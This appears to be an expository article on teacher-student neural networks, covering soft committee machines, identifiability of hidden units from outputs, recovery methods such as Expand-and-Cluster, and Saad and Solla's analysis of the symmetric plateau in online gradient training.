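# When a student network recovers its teacher's internal structure and when it only imitates the outputs

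## Teacher and student networks, and what it means to recover one

Researchers feed inputs to a neural network with fixed weights, the teacher, and record its outputs. They then adjust the weights of a second network, the student, until its outputs on those inputs are close to the teacher's. Engineers call this procedure distillation and often use it to make a small model that imitates a large one with less computation. Statistical physicists have used it since the 1980s as a model of learning in general. In both uses, the student receives only the teacher's outputs. A student whose outputs match the teacher's may contain the same internal parts, or different parts that together produce the same outputs. Which happens depends on the sizes of the two networks, the number of examples and the training method.

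### The soft committee machine

The simplest network in which the question arises has two layers of weights. Its input is a list of N numbers, $\xi = (\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N)$, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Between the input and the output is a layer of hidden units, each with its own N weights, which form its incoming weight vector $J_i$. Each unit multiplies every input number by the matching weight and adds the products to get the scalar product $J_i \cdot \xi$. It then applies a fixed activation function g to this sum, and the result is the unit's activation. The network multiplies each activation by an output weight and adds the results to get a single number.

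Two activation functions are common in this field. The error function, $g(x) = \mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt{2})$, is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $g(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The curve has to bend because if g were a straight line, the hidden layer would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, and it would make no sense to ask which unit does what.

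Physicists simplified the network further by fixing every output weight at 1, so that each hidden unit has an equal say. This is the soft committee machine, "soft" because the members give graded answers where an ordinary committee would vote yes or no. As Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, recount, the first committee machines gave each member a separate portion of the input, and physicists soon extended the analysis to members that all see the whole of it. In the version of Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, a student with K hidden units and a teacher with M hidden units compute

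$$\text{student: } \sum_{i=1}^{K} g(J_i \cdot \xi) \qquad\qquad \text{teacher: } \sum_{n=1}^{M} g(B_n \cdot \xi)$$

where $B_n$ is the incoming weight vector of teacher unit n. The teacher's vectors stay fixed, and training changes only the student's. The training set consists of P random inputs, each paired with the teacher's output. In a short companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, the same two authors call the task realizable when K = M, over-realizable when K > M and unrealizable when K < M, since a committee with too few members cannot in general reproduce the teacher exactly.

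### Overlaps and the generalization error

To compare two hidden units, one takes the scalar product of their incoming weight vectors, their overlap. There are three sets of these:

$$R_{in} = J_i \cdot B_n, \qquad Q_{ik} = J_i \cdot J_k, \qquad T_{nm} = B_n \cdot B_m$$

R contains the overlaps between student and teacher units, Q those among student units, and T those among teacher units. (Some papers use longer weight vectors and divide by N, which gives the same overlaps.) The most common teacher has weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so $T_{nm}$ is 1 when n = m and 0 otherwise. If a student vector also has length 1, an overlap of 1 with a teacher vector means the two are identical. Before training, the student-teacher overlaps are of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.04 for an image of 784 pixels. During training, each student unit may align with one particular teacher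 unit, producing a large entry in each row of R. Physicists call this specialization.

The student's performance is its generalization error, the average squared difference between its output and the teacher's on new inputs. Physicists usually include a factor of one half. With $x_i = J_i \cdot \xi$ and $y_n = B_n \cdot \xi$ for the sums that reach the hidden units, and angle brackets for the average over inputs,

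$$\epsilon_g = \frac{1}{2}\Big\langle \Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i) - \sum_{n=1}^{M} g(y_n)\Big]^2 \Big\rangle$$

On its face this is an average over all N input numbers, and N may be in the thousands. Random inputs make it tractable, by a route that Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, set out step by step. The inputs enter the error only through the K + M sums $x_i$ and $y_n$. Suppose that the components of $\xi$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the sums are Gaussian too, jointly, with mean 0. A joint Gaussian distribution with mean 0 has no other properties than its variances and covariances, and these are the overlaps. To see this for one student unit and one teacher unit, write out the product:

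$$\langle x_i y_n \rangle = \sum_{a,b} J_{ia} B_{nb} \langle \xi_a \xi_b \rangle = \sum_a J_{ia} B_{na} = R_{in}$$

The double sum shrinks to a single one because different input components are uncorrelated. Expanding the square in the error leaves only averages of products of two activations, such as $\langle g(x_i) g(y_n) \rangle$, and each of these depends on three overlaps at most. For the error function the averages have a closed form, and the result is

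$$\epsilon_g = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big\{ \sum_{i,k} \arcsin\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+Q_{kk}}} + \sum_{n,m} \arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}\sqrt{1+T_{mm}}} - 2\sum_{i,n} \arcsin\frac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}} \Big\}$$

With one hidden unit in each network and both vectors of length 1, the formula reduces to $\frac{1}{\pi}[\frac{\pi}{3} - 2\arcsin\frac{R}{2}]$. The error is 0.33 when the vectors are at right angles, 0.17 when their overlap $R$ is one half, and 0 when they coincide.

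A student with three hidden units and 784 inputs has 2,352 weights, but its error against a three-unit teacher depends on just 21 distinct overlaps, six of which belong to the teacher and never change. ReLU units need a different formula, which Afanah and Rosenow (2025) give in terms of the same overlaps in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*. They note that once the student has as many hidden units as inputs, there are more overlaps than weights, and they replace the full tables of overlaps with three aggregate quantities.

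Other independent inputs should give results similar to Gaussian ones, because the central limit theorem makes a sum of very many small independent contributions close to Gaussian. This argument doesn't cover real images, whose neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Goldt and colleagues replaced the random inputs with handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and found the same relation between a student's final error and its number of surplus hidden units. This supports one result in small networks, but it doesn't show that every formula holds for natural data.

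### Swapping two hidden units

A network with two hidden units and output weights 3 and 5 has the output $3g(J_1 \cdot \xi) + 5g(J_2 \cdot \xi)$. Exchanging the units gives the first the vector $J_2$ and output weight 5, and the second the vector $J_1$ and output weight 3. The output becomes $5g(J_2 \cdot \xi) + 3g(J_1 \cdot \xi)$, which is the same sum in a different order, so the function stays the same even though every weight may have changed. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) trace this permutation symmetry to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. It holds only if each unit's output weight moves with its vector. A layer of ten distinct units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

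No amount of data can therefore reveal which teacher unit was "number one", so a sensible definition of recovery has to ignore the numbering. Swapping two student units only swaps two rows in the table R, and the error formula gives the same value because it sums over all rows. Zhao and colleagues list two further symmetries that leave the network's output unchanged. With an S-shaped curve such as tanh, you can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, and with ReLU, you can double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing one. The soft committee machine rules both out by holding its output weights at 1, which is part of its appeal.

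### Three grades of match

The weakest grade is a functional match, in which student and teacher give equal outputs on the inputs considered. Even if the outputs match on every possible input, the hidden layers can differ. For example, the teacher could be a ReLU committee with two inputs and three hidden units, whose incoming vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the student could have the opposite vectors, (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). On the input (2, 1), the teacher's units have activations 2, 1 and 0, and the student's have 0, 0 and 3, so both outputs are 3. The outputs agree everywhere because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, which means that the two outputs differ by the dot product of the input with the sum of the teacher's three vectors, and that sum is zero. Yet the student's hidden activity cannot be worked out from the teacher's, because the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1) both produce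 the activity 0, 0 and 1 in the teacher but activate different units in the student.

Spare hidden units make it easier for networks with the same outputs to differ internally. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied small ReLU networks that compute XOR, a function of two yes/no inputs that is true when exactly one of them is. They added hidden units that have no effect on the output, and duplicated and rescaled units. For each network, they tabulated how similar the hidden layer's responses were for every pair of inputs, a common way of comparing brains with models. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables.

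A closer grade is a linear match, in which each student unit's activity is a fixed weighted sum of the teacher units' activities and the mixing can be undone. Suppose the teacher's hidden activities are a and b and its output is 3a + b. A student with hidden activities a + b and a − b, and output weights 2 and 1, has the same output. The student's hidden layer contains all the teacher's information, but no student unit carries a alone or b alone. In a network without nonlinear activation functions, every such mixing is possible without changing the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, write this as replacing the first weight matrix $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and the second, $W_2$, with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$. The changes cancel in the product $W_2W_1$, which alone determines the output. Using this and some further freedom in directions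 irrelevant to the task, they chose weights that made the hidden activity trace the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy.

A single layer of ReLU or erf units usually cannot mix in this way, because g(a + b) is not g(a) + g(b), but a later layer of a deep network can, because the layers below it can prepare the mixture. The comparison is also meaningful only with enough test inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) relay an objection by Kornblith and others that if a layer has more units than there are test inputs, any two layers whose responses are linearly independent count as equal up to a linear map, whatever they compute.

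The closest grade is unit recovery, in which at least one student unit reproduces each teacher unit, up to relabelling, sign or scale. For a soft committee machine with K = M = 3 and the usual teacher, it looks like this:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row and each column contains a single 1. Student unit 1 matches teacher unit 2, student unit 2 matches teacher unit 3, and so on, with the last student unit matching teacher unit 1. A student with spare units or adjustable output weights can recover every teacher unit and still produce different outputs, because it can combine the units wrongly.

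Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, make nearly the same distinction between the two closer grades, which they call weak and strong alignment. They score strong alignment by the share of one network's units that have an exact partner in the other. The distinction matters in practice. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, trained networks to classify data generated from underlying variables they had chosen, which here play the role of the teacher's hidden units. Every configuration reached a near-perfect linear match with the true variables, so measuring only that match would have shown no difference between them. Only one combination, sparse non-negative variables with a ReLU at the network's last hidden layer, went on to give each unit its own variable, and it did so slowly.

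### Why physicists start from a known teacher

With ordinary data, nobody knows what the correct hidden units are, or whether any exist. Physicists avoid this problem by constructing the teacher themselves. They can then use the table R to measure recovery at any point in training, separately from the error. They can also define a student as too large when it has more hidden units than its teacher, a definition Goldt and colleagues prefer to the usual comparison of parameters with training examples. Because the source of the data is fully specified, they can calculate what typically happens, whereas much of classical learning theory provides bounds for the worst case.

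Experiments on larger networks have the same advantage. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) trained several oversized students on one teacher's outputs and grouped the students' incoming weight vectors by similarity. Vectors close to a teacher unit's appeared consistently across the students, while those of surplus units varied arbitrarily. With the 60,000 MNIST images as inputs, the method recovered teachers of up to 256 hidden units. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) reports another group's failed attempt to recover a teacher with 512 hidden units using the same images. The group suspects that 60,000 outputs were too few to determine the teacher's 407,000 parameters, so the students fitted the training data in some other way. They could recognise the failure because they had the teacher's weights to compare with.

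Training on outputs reduces the difference between the student's output and the teacher's, without comparing their hidden units. A student that brings this difference to zero has, by definition, a functional match on the training inputs. A closer match needs a further explanation. Perhaps no other arrangement of units could produce those outputs, or perhaps the training method tends to arrive at the teacher's arrangement even though others exist. The question is which grade of match training on outputs produces, and under what conditions.

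## When equal outputs imply equal hidden units

Identifiability is the question of whether a network's function determines its weights. The function never determines them completely, because reordering the hidden units leaves it unchanged, so a theorem has to list the changes it disregards. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, call a class of networks identifiable up to certain changes if any two networks in the class with the same function differ only by those changes. The definition is useful only when the list is short and explicit, since every class is trivially identifiable up to "any change that preserves the function". Where a useful theorem holds for a class containing both student and teacher, a student that matches the teacher's function has recovered the teacher's hidden units up to the listed changes, whatever the training method.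 Inferring a system's objectives from its behaviour raises the same question.

### Squared and linear units

Suppose that each hidden unit squares its sum, so that $g(x) = x^2$. A teacher with two inputs and incoming vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the output $\xi_1^2 + \xi_2^2$. Now give a student the same two vectors, both turned through an angle θ: (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). Its output is

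$$(\xi_1\cos\theta + \xi_2\sin\theta)^2 + (-\xi_1\sin\theta + \xi_2\cos\theta)^2 = \xi_1^2 + \xi_2^2$$

The cross terms cancel, and because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, the remaining terms add up to the squared length of the input. Pythagoras's theorem gives the same length in any pair of perpendicular axes.

At 45 degrees, every overlap between a student and a teacher unit has size 0.71, so neither student unit resembles one teacher unit more than the other. The student's activities are not even a linear function of the teacher's, because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give the teacher's units the activities 1 and 1, while the student's activities are 2 and 0 for the first input and 0 and 2 for the second. More examples cannot help, because the error is already zero on every possible input.

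The same happens with any number of units. If J is the matrix whose rows are the student's incoming vectors, the output is $\sum_i (J_i \cdot \xi)^2 = \xi^T J^T J\, \xi$. Replacing J with QJ, where Q is any rotation, leaves $J^T J$ unchanged. The examples can therefore determine $J^T J$ but nothing more about J. With two inputs, $J^T J$ has three distinct entries, which three well-chosen examples are enough to determine.

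Equal outputs constrain linear hidden units even less. In a committee with $g(x) = x$, the output depends only on the sum of the incoming vectors, so a student with vectors (5, −3) and (−4, 4) exactly imitates a teacher with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Transformers, the architecture most modern language models use, also have linear parts. An attention head scores the relevance of one word to another by taking the scalar product of a query vector and a key vector, each a linear function of its word's representation. Zhao and colleagues point out that one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing any score. One therefore cannot determine the teacher's third query component, for example, from its outputs.

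### Why S-shaped units are identifiable

The soft committee machine with error-function units behaves quite differently, and a short calculation shows why. Take an input ξ and scale it by a number t. The error function is an infinite sum of odd powers, so the student's output is

$$c_1 t \sum_i x_i + c_3 t^3 \sum_i x_i^3 + c_5 t^5 \sum_i x_i^5 + \dots$$

where $x_i = J_i \cdot \xi$ as before and none of the constants $c_1, c_3, \dots$ is zero. If student and teacher agree for every t, their units must have the same sum, the same sum of cubes, and so on. Suppose the teacher has two units, and for this input their sums are 2 and 1. These add up to 3 and their cubes to 9, and no other pair of numbers has both properties. A network of squared units would reveal only the sum of squares, 5, which infinitely many pairs share.

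The reasoning is similar with more units. The largest number dominates the high powers, so one can identify it, subtract its contribution and repeat with the rest. This procedure misses only zeros and opposite pairs such as 4 and −4, which cancel in every odd power. The student's sums must therefore equal the teacher's in some order for every input. Because there are only finitely many orders, one of them must hold throughout some region of inputs, and two vectors with equal scalar products throughout a region are the same. A student with K = M and zero error has therefore recovered every unit, provided the teacher has no zero vector and no two opposite vectors.

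This argument covers networks with output weights fixed at 1 and no biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum before applying the activation function). Héctor Sussmann proved a more general theorem in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer, biases and adjustable output weights. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, state its three conditions:

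- No unit has an incoming vector of zero, which would make its activity constant.
- No unit has an output weight of zero.
- No two units have the same incoming vector and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

Each condition excludes a unit that one could delete or merge with another, so a network that meets all three is called irreducible. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only in the order of the units and in sign reversals. A network with three hidden units therefore has 48 equivalent versions (six orders times eight choices of sign). The two networks need to agree only on some region of inputs, however small, because tanh is analytic and a tanh network's values in any region therefore determine its values everywhere.

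Charles Fefferman extended the result to networks with many hidden layers. The full proof is in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994), and Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch it. For real inputs tanh stays between −1 and 1, but if the input may be a complex number, tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, its poles. For a first-layer unit that computes tanh(wt + b) from a single input t, the poles lie at

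$$t = \frac{-b + i\pi(m + \tfrac{1}{2})}{w}, \qquad m = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

The spacing of a first-layer unit's poles gives the size of w, and their position then gives b, up to a common sign. Each second-layer unit applies tanh to a sum that becomes infinite at these poles, so it has its own sequence of poles crowding around each one. The third layer's poles crowd around the second's. Fefferman could use this pattern to work out the number of layers, then the number of units in each, and finally the weights.

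Poles from different units can be hard to separate. If one unit had poles at the odd whole numbers and another at the even ones, together they would look like a single unit with poles at all whole numbers. Fefferman therefore required that the ratio of any two weights leading from one unit into the next layer not be a fraction with a denominator up to 100 times the square of the next layer's width, or 10,000 for a layer of ten units. He also required every weight and bias to be nonzero, and the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value. Randomly drawn weights almost always satisfy these conditions, but a network with one deleted connection doesn't. Vlačić and Bölcskei later showed that, for tanh networks of any depth and any pattern of connections, it is enough that every unit contributes to the output and that no two units with the same sources have equal or opposite incoming weights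 and biases.

All of these theorems assume that the two functions agree on a whole region, but an actual student sees only finitely many examples. In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) prove that finitely many can be enough. If a tanh network has known layer sizes and p parameters, its exact outputs at 2p + 1 inputs determine the function, for almost every choice of those inputs. If the network has no redundant units, they also determine the weights, up to the order and sign of the units. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden units with biases and one output has 2,359 parameters, so 4,719 examples suffice. Grohs and Trödler also prove that a form of gradient descent finds the weights from any starting point sufficiently close to them, but their proof doesn't cover starting points further away.

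### ReLU networks and the inputs they need

The function of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet in creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which some unit's sum passes through zero and the unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit has a straight crease, whose direction and position give the unit's incoming vector and bias up to a factor. The crease alone doesn't show which side the unit is active on. Reversing all three vectors of the ReLU committee with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) left every crease in place, which is how the reversed committee could compute the same function.

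*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions that rule out such cases. If two networks have the same layer sizes, their outputs agree on a region of inputs, and both satisfy the following four conditions, then they differ only in the order of the units and in the positive rescaling of incoming against outgoing weights that ReLU always allows.

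- The incoming vectors in each hidden layer are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. No layer can then have more units than the one before it, or than there are inputs.
- Each unit's crease passes through the interior of the region that the inputs cover, or, for a later layer, of the region that the previous layer's activities cover.
- Wherever a unit switches on or off, the later layers pass the change on to the output.
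- Creases from later layers never join up into a complete straight crease across the region, since one could then mistake them for a crease from the earlier layer.

A single unit illustrates the second condition. The network max(0, ξ + a) − a has the output ξ for every input of at least 1, whatever the positive number a. If the examples all lie in that range, no number of them can distinguish a = 1 from a = 5. Yet at the input −3 the two outputs are −1 and −3. For the fourth condition, Bona-Pellissier and his co-authors compare two networks with two hidden layers of one unit each:

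$$-\max(0,\, 1 - \max(0, \xi)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\, 1 - \max(0, 1 - \xi)) - 1$$

Both functions equal −1 up to ξ = 0, rise to 0 at ξ = 1 and stay there. In the first network, the first layer produces the crease at ξ = 0 and the second layer produces the crease at ξ = 1. In the second network, the reverse is true. It is therefore impossible to tell from the function alone which layer produced which crease.

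With one hidden layer, the conditions are easy to meet. The usual teacher, whose weight vectors are at right angles, meets them when it has no more hidden units than inputs and the inputs are Gaussian, because Gaussian inputs cover the whole space. A ReLU committee student of the same size with linearly independent weight vectors and zero error has then recovered every unit, and the units can't be rescaled because the output weights are fixed. For tanh networks, agreement on one small region is enough, but a ReLU unit can be identified only if the inputs fall on both sides of its crease. The region must also have the full dimension of the input space. If a pixel is black in every image, for example, its value is always zero, so the weights attached to it never affect the output. In work that Zhao and colleagues survey, Grigsby and others found that ReLU networks with larger inputs and layers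 less often had ways to change their weights without changing their outputs, beyond reordering and rescaling units, while deeper networks had them more often.

### Spare units at exactly zero error

Two irreducible tanh networks that compute the same function have the same number of hidden units. A student with more hidden units than its irreducible teacher can therefore compute the teacher's function only if some of the student's units are redundant. Şimşek and colleagues worked out in 2021 what forms these redundant units can take in networks with one hidden layer, and *Expand-and-Cluster* restates their theorem.

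The reasoning is short. For suitable activation functions, units with different incoming vectors are linearly independent as functions: no weighted sum of them is zero on every input unless all the weights are zero. If the student's error is exactly zero, its output minus the teacher's is such a sum. Collect the terms with the same incoming vector, and the weights in each group must add up to zero. A group that contains a teacher unit with output weight 1 must also contain student units whose output weights add up to 1, for instance 0.3 and 0.7. In a group without a teacher unit, the student's own output weights must cancel, for instance 0.4 and −0.4. Altogether,

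$$0.3\, g(B_1 \cdot \xi) + 0.7\, g(B_1 \cdot \xi) + 0.4\, g(v \cdot \xi) - 0.4\, g(v \cdot \xi) = g(B_1 \cdot \xi)$$

where the vector v can be anything. Every teacher unit has at least one copy in the student, because an empty group could not supply its output weight. To get the teacher back, you merge the duplicates, add up their output weights and delete the groups that cancel.

Şimşek and colleagues assumed networks without biases, inputs that cover the whole space, and an error averaged over all inputs. The activation function had to be analytic, with infinitely many nonzero derivatives of both even and odd order at zero. This excludes squared units, whose derivatives vanish after the second. It also excludes erf and tanh, which are symmetric about the origin, so a student unit can copy a teacher unit with the signs of its incoming and output weights reversed. In the soft committee machine,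 every output weight is fixed at 1, so duplicates cannot split a teacher unit's output weight into 0.3 and 0.7. A single surplus erf unit must have an incoming weight vector of zero, while two surplus units can also cancel each other by having opposite vectors.

*Expand-and-Cluster* extends the list to units with biases and to the common activation functions. A unit with a bias but zero incoming weights can contribute a constant, which other units or the next layer's biases cancel. ReLU, softplus and GELU all satisfy σ(−z) = σ(z) − z, so a student unit can have the reverse of a teacher unit's vector as long as other student units together supply the missing linear term. The vector is therefore identifiable only up to its sign for these functions.

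### Recovering a teacher from several students

In practice, training stops with a small error remaining. The copies of teacher units are then only approximate, and the surplus units point in arbitrary directions without cancelling exactly. This makes it hard to tell an inaccurate copy from a surplus unit in a single student, so *Expand-and-Cluster* compares several.

The method first widens the student until training brings the error close to zero, typically at about four times the teacher's width, because students of the teacher's own width tend to get stuck. It then trains several students of this size from different random starts and pools their incoming vectors. A clustering algorithm repeatedly merges the closest groups of vectors. The method keeps the groups whose vectors come from a large share of the students and point in nearly the same direction, and turns each group into a single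 unit. Finally, it fine-tunes the reconstructed network on the teacher's outputs. For deep teachers, it reconstructs one layer at a time and retrains the students on that layer's activity, since higher layers align with the teacher's only at extremely low errors.

The main test used 150 small synthetic teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden units. Their outputs varied across the input space like a checkerboard, which makes them much harder to learn than teachers with random vectors. With students four times as wide as the teachers, the method recovered 118 teachers. It found the exact number of hidden units for 111 of them and at most four extra units for the other seven.

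For larger teachers trained on images, the paper's abstract reports that students had less than 10% more units than their teachers. This holds for ten of the fifteen one-hidden-layer teachers the paper lists. Four other students were 11% to 28% too large, and the student of a 64-unit ReLU teacher trained on colour photographs had about 123 units. The students needed the teacher's numerical score for every class, not just the name of the most probable class. They did not need the teacher's training data. For a teacher trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing worked about as well as the digits.

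### How close to zero the error must be

For the synthetic teachers, "recovered" meant a root-mean-square error of at most $10^{-14}$, near the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The networks reconstructed from image teachers had errors between 0.0003 and 0.008, but most of their incoming vectors still pointed in almost exactly the right direction. Their average cosine distance to the teacher's vectors (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) ranged from 0.00003 to 0.014, where 0.014 corresponds to an angle of about ten degrees. So units can be recognisable in practice even when the error is far above zero.

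The theorems offer no such tolerance, however, and the error that is small enough for one teacher may be far too large for another. Consider a teacher with two tanh units and a student with one:

$$\text{teacher: } 100\tanh(0.01\,\xi_1) + 100\tanh(0.01\,\xi_2) \qquad \text{student: } 200\tanh(0.005\,(\xi_1 + \xi_2))$$

For all inputs between −1 and 1, the two outputs differ by less than 0.00003. The sums that reach these units are so small that tanh is almost linear there, and linear units can be recombined without changing the output. Only the tiny cubic and higher terms distinguish the two networks. If training stops at an error of 0.0001, the outputs do not show that the teacher has two units.

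A falling error also doesn't always bring the weights closer to the teacher's. Bona-Pellissier and his co-authors cite a proof that, for every activation function in practical use, there are networks whose outputs approach zero everywhere while their weights grow without limit. Grohs and Trödler show that if noise changes the teacher's outputs by at most ε at the sampled inputs, and the student fits these noisy outputs to within η, then the two functions differ by at most (ε + η)/δ anywhere in the input region, where δ is positive but can be very small. With δ = 0.001, a combined error of 0.0001 on the examples could allow an error as large as 0.1 elsewhere.

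Bioli and colleagues proved a partial guarantee for tanh networks with one hidden layer. If every student in a sequence has the same number of hidden units as an irreducible teacher, and the students' error approaches zero, their weights stay bounded. The weights must then accumulate around certain values, and a student with those values computes exactly the teacher's function. By Sussmann's theorem, its hidden units are the teacher's, up to order and sign. The students in the sequence therefore approach the teacher unit by unit. However, the proof gives no rate, so we can't use it to calculate how far a student with a given error is from the teacher, and it doesn't apply to students with more hidden units than the teacher.

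## How hidden units separate during gradient training

A student with error-function activations that is the same size as its teacher and reaches zero error has recovered every teacher unit. The theorems that prove this don't cover whether training reaches zero error or how the hidden units change along the way. Saad and Solla answered both questions in 1995 for online learning, in which the student trains on each example only once. Online learning is a simplification for image classifiers, which usually train on the same images many times. But Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) point out in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that it is close to current practice for large language models, which train on most of their text only once or twice.

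### From weight updates to equations for the overlaps

After each example, gradient descent moves every incoming weight vector a short way in the direction that reduces the error on that example:

$$J_i \;\to\; J_i + \frac{\eta}{N}\,\delta_i\,\xi, \qquad \delta_i = g'(x_i)\Big[\sum_{n} g(y_n) - \sum_{j} g(x_j)\Big]$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the bracket is the amount by which the teacher's output exceeds the student's. The bracket is the same for every student unit, and only the factor $g'(x_i)$, the slope of the activation function at the unit's own sum, differs between units. Two student units with identical vectors therefore receive identical updates and stay identical, so units can separate only if their vectors differ at the start.

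To see how the overlaps change, take the scalar product of the update with a teacher vector $B_n$. Since $\xi \cdot B_n = y_n$, the overlap $R_{in}$ changes by $\frac{\eta}{N}\delta_i y_n$. Multiplying two updated student vectors gives the change in $Q_{ik}$:

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\big(\delta_i x_k + \delta_k x_i\big) + \frac{\eta^2}{N^2}\,\delta_i\delta_k\,(\xi\cdot\xi)$$

The squared length $\xi\cdot\xi$ of a random input is very close to N, so the last term is also of order 1/N.

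Each single change is tiny and mostly random. Suppose that N is a million. Over the next 10,000 examples the overlaps move by something like 0.01, so all of these examples meet nearly the same student, and their random contributions largely cancel. As N grows, the cancellation becomes complete and only the average change remains. If P counts the examples so far, P/N serves as a measure of time, and

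$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d(P/N)} = \eta\,\langle \delta_i y_n\rangle, \qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{d(P/N)} = \eta\,\langle \delta_i x_k + \delta_k x_i\rangle + \eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle$$

These equations would be of little use if the averages depended on the individual weights. They don't, because a fresh input is independent of the current weights. The sums $x_i$ and $y_n$ are then jointly Gaussian, with the overlaps as their covariances, just as in the calculation of the generalization error. With error-function units, the averages even have closed forms. For three such sums u, v and w with covariances C, Saad and Solla give in their companion paper

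$$\langle g'(u)\,v\,g(w)\rangle = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{C_{vw}(1+C_{uu}) - C_{uv}C_{uw}}{(1+C_{uu})\sqrt{(1+C_{uu})(1+C_{ww}) - C_{uw}^2}}$$

and a similar expression covers the η² term. For a student and teacher with three hidden units each, this makes 15 equations, one for each overlap that changes.

This derivation is a heuristic argument from physics, and Goldt and colleagues gave a proof only in 2019. They showed that over the first TN examples, for any fixed T, the overlaps in an actual training run differ on average from the solution of the equations by at most $C/\sqrt{N}$, where C depends on T but not on N. They proved that the average effect of one example agrees with the equations up to an error of order $N^{-3/2}$, and that the random part of each step has a variance of order $N^{-2}$. Over TN steps these variances add up to about 1/N, which corresponds to a deviation of about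 $1/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a finite number of hidden units, and an activation function that is bounded along with its first two derivatives. In a single run with 784 inputs and a four-unit teacher, the measured error followed the computed curve closely.

The error function satisfies the last assumption and ReLU doesn't, but *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (Straat and Biehl, 2019) derives similar equations for ReLU networks. The equations agree well with simulations, and ReLU units behave much like S-shaped ones. *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2025) obtains results for any learning rate.

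### Three student units that act as one

Saad and Solla solved their equations for K = M = 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual teacher with perpendicular vectors of length 1. They gave the student vectors random squared lengths between 0 and 0.5 and set all the other overlaps to random values below $10^{-12}$.

With the student-teacher overlaps so close to zero, the equation for $R_{in}$ reduces to a growth rate of $\sqrt{2}\,\eta/(\pi\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}})$, which contains no reference to n. Every student unit turns toward all three teacher units at once, and so toward their sum. The growth stops when all the student-teacher overlaps are equal and the student vectors coincide. For small learning rates, the equations have a fixed point there, with

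$$Q_{ii} = Q_{ik} = \frac{1}{2K-1} = 0.2, \qquad R_{in} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}} \approx 0.26$$

At this point each student vector equals $0.26\,(B_1+B_2+B_3)$, whose squared length is $3 \times 0.26^2 \approx 0.2$. Because its three hidden units are identical, the student computes the same function as a single unit with an output weight of 3.

It does so with some success. The error is

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{K}{\pi}\Big\{\frac{\pi}{6} - K\arcsin\frac{1}{2K}\Big\} = 0.0203$$

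whereas a student with all its weights at zero has an error of 0.5. The student has removed 96% of the error without recovering a single unit, and each of its vectors is still 55 degrees away from every teacher vector. The error then stays almost constant for a long time, which is the symmetric plateau.

The learning rate slightly alters this picture. At 0.1, the mutual overlaps of the student units agree with the predicted 0.2, but their squared lengths are larger by an amount Δ. The excess comes from components at right angles to all the teacher vectors, which the noise of single-example updates keeps stirring up. These components add about 0.8Δ to the error when K = 3, and Δ grows with the learning rate, so faster training gives a higher plateau. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its formula and its explanation both support this version.)

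### The escape

The fixed point is unstable. Saad and Solla examined small departures from it and found one that matters: each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by r, and its overlaps with the K − 1 others fall by r/(K − 1) each. Different student units pick different teacher units. This departure grows exponentially,

$$r \propto \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{\tau}\cdot\frac{P}{N}\Big), \qquad \tau = \frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}$$

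For K = 3, τ is 21.7, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the departure increases tenfold with every 500N examples.

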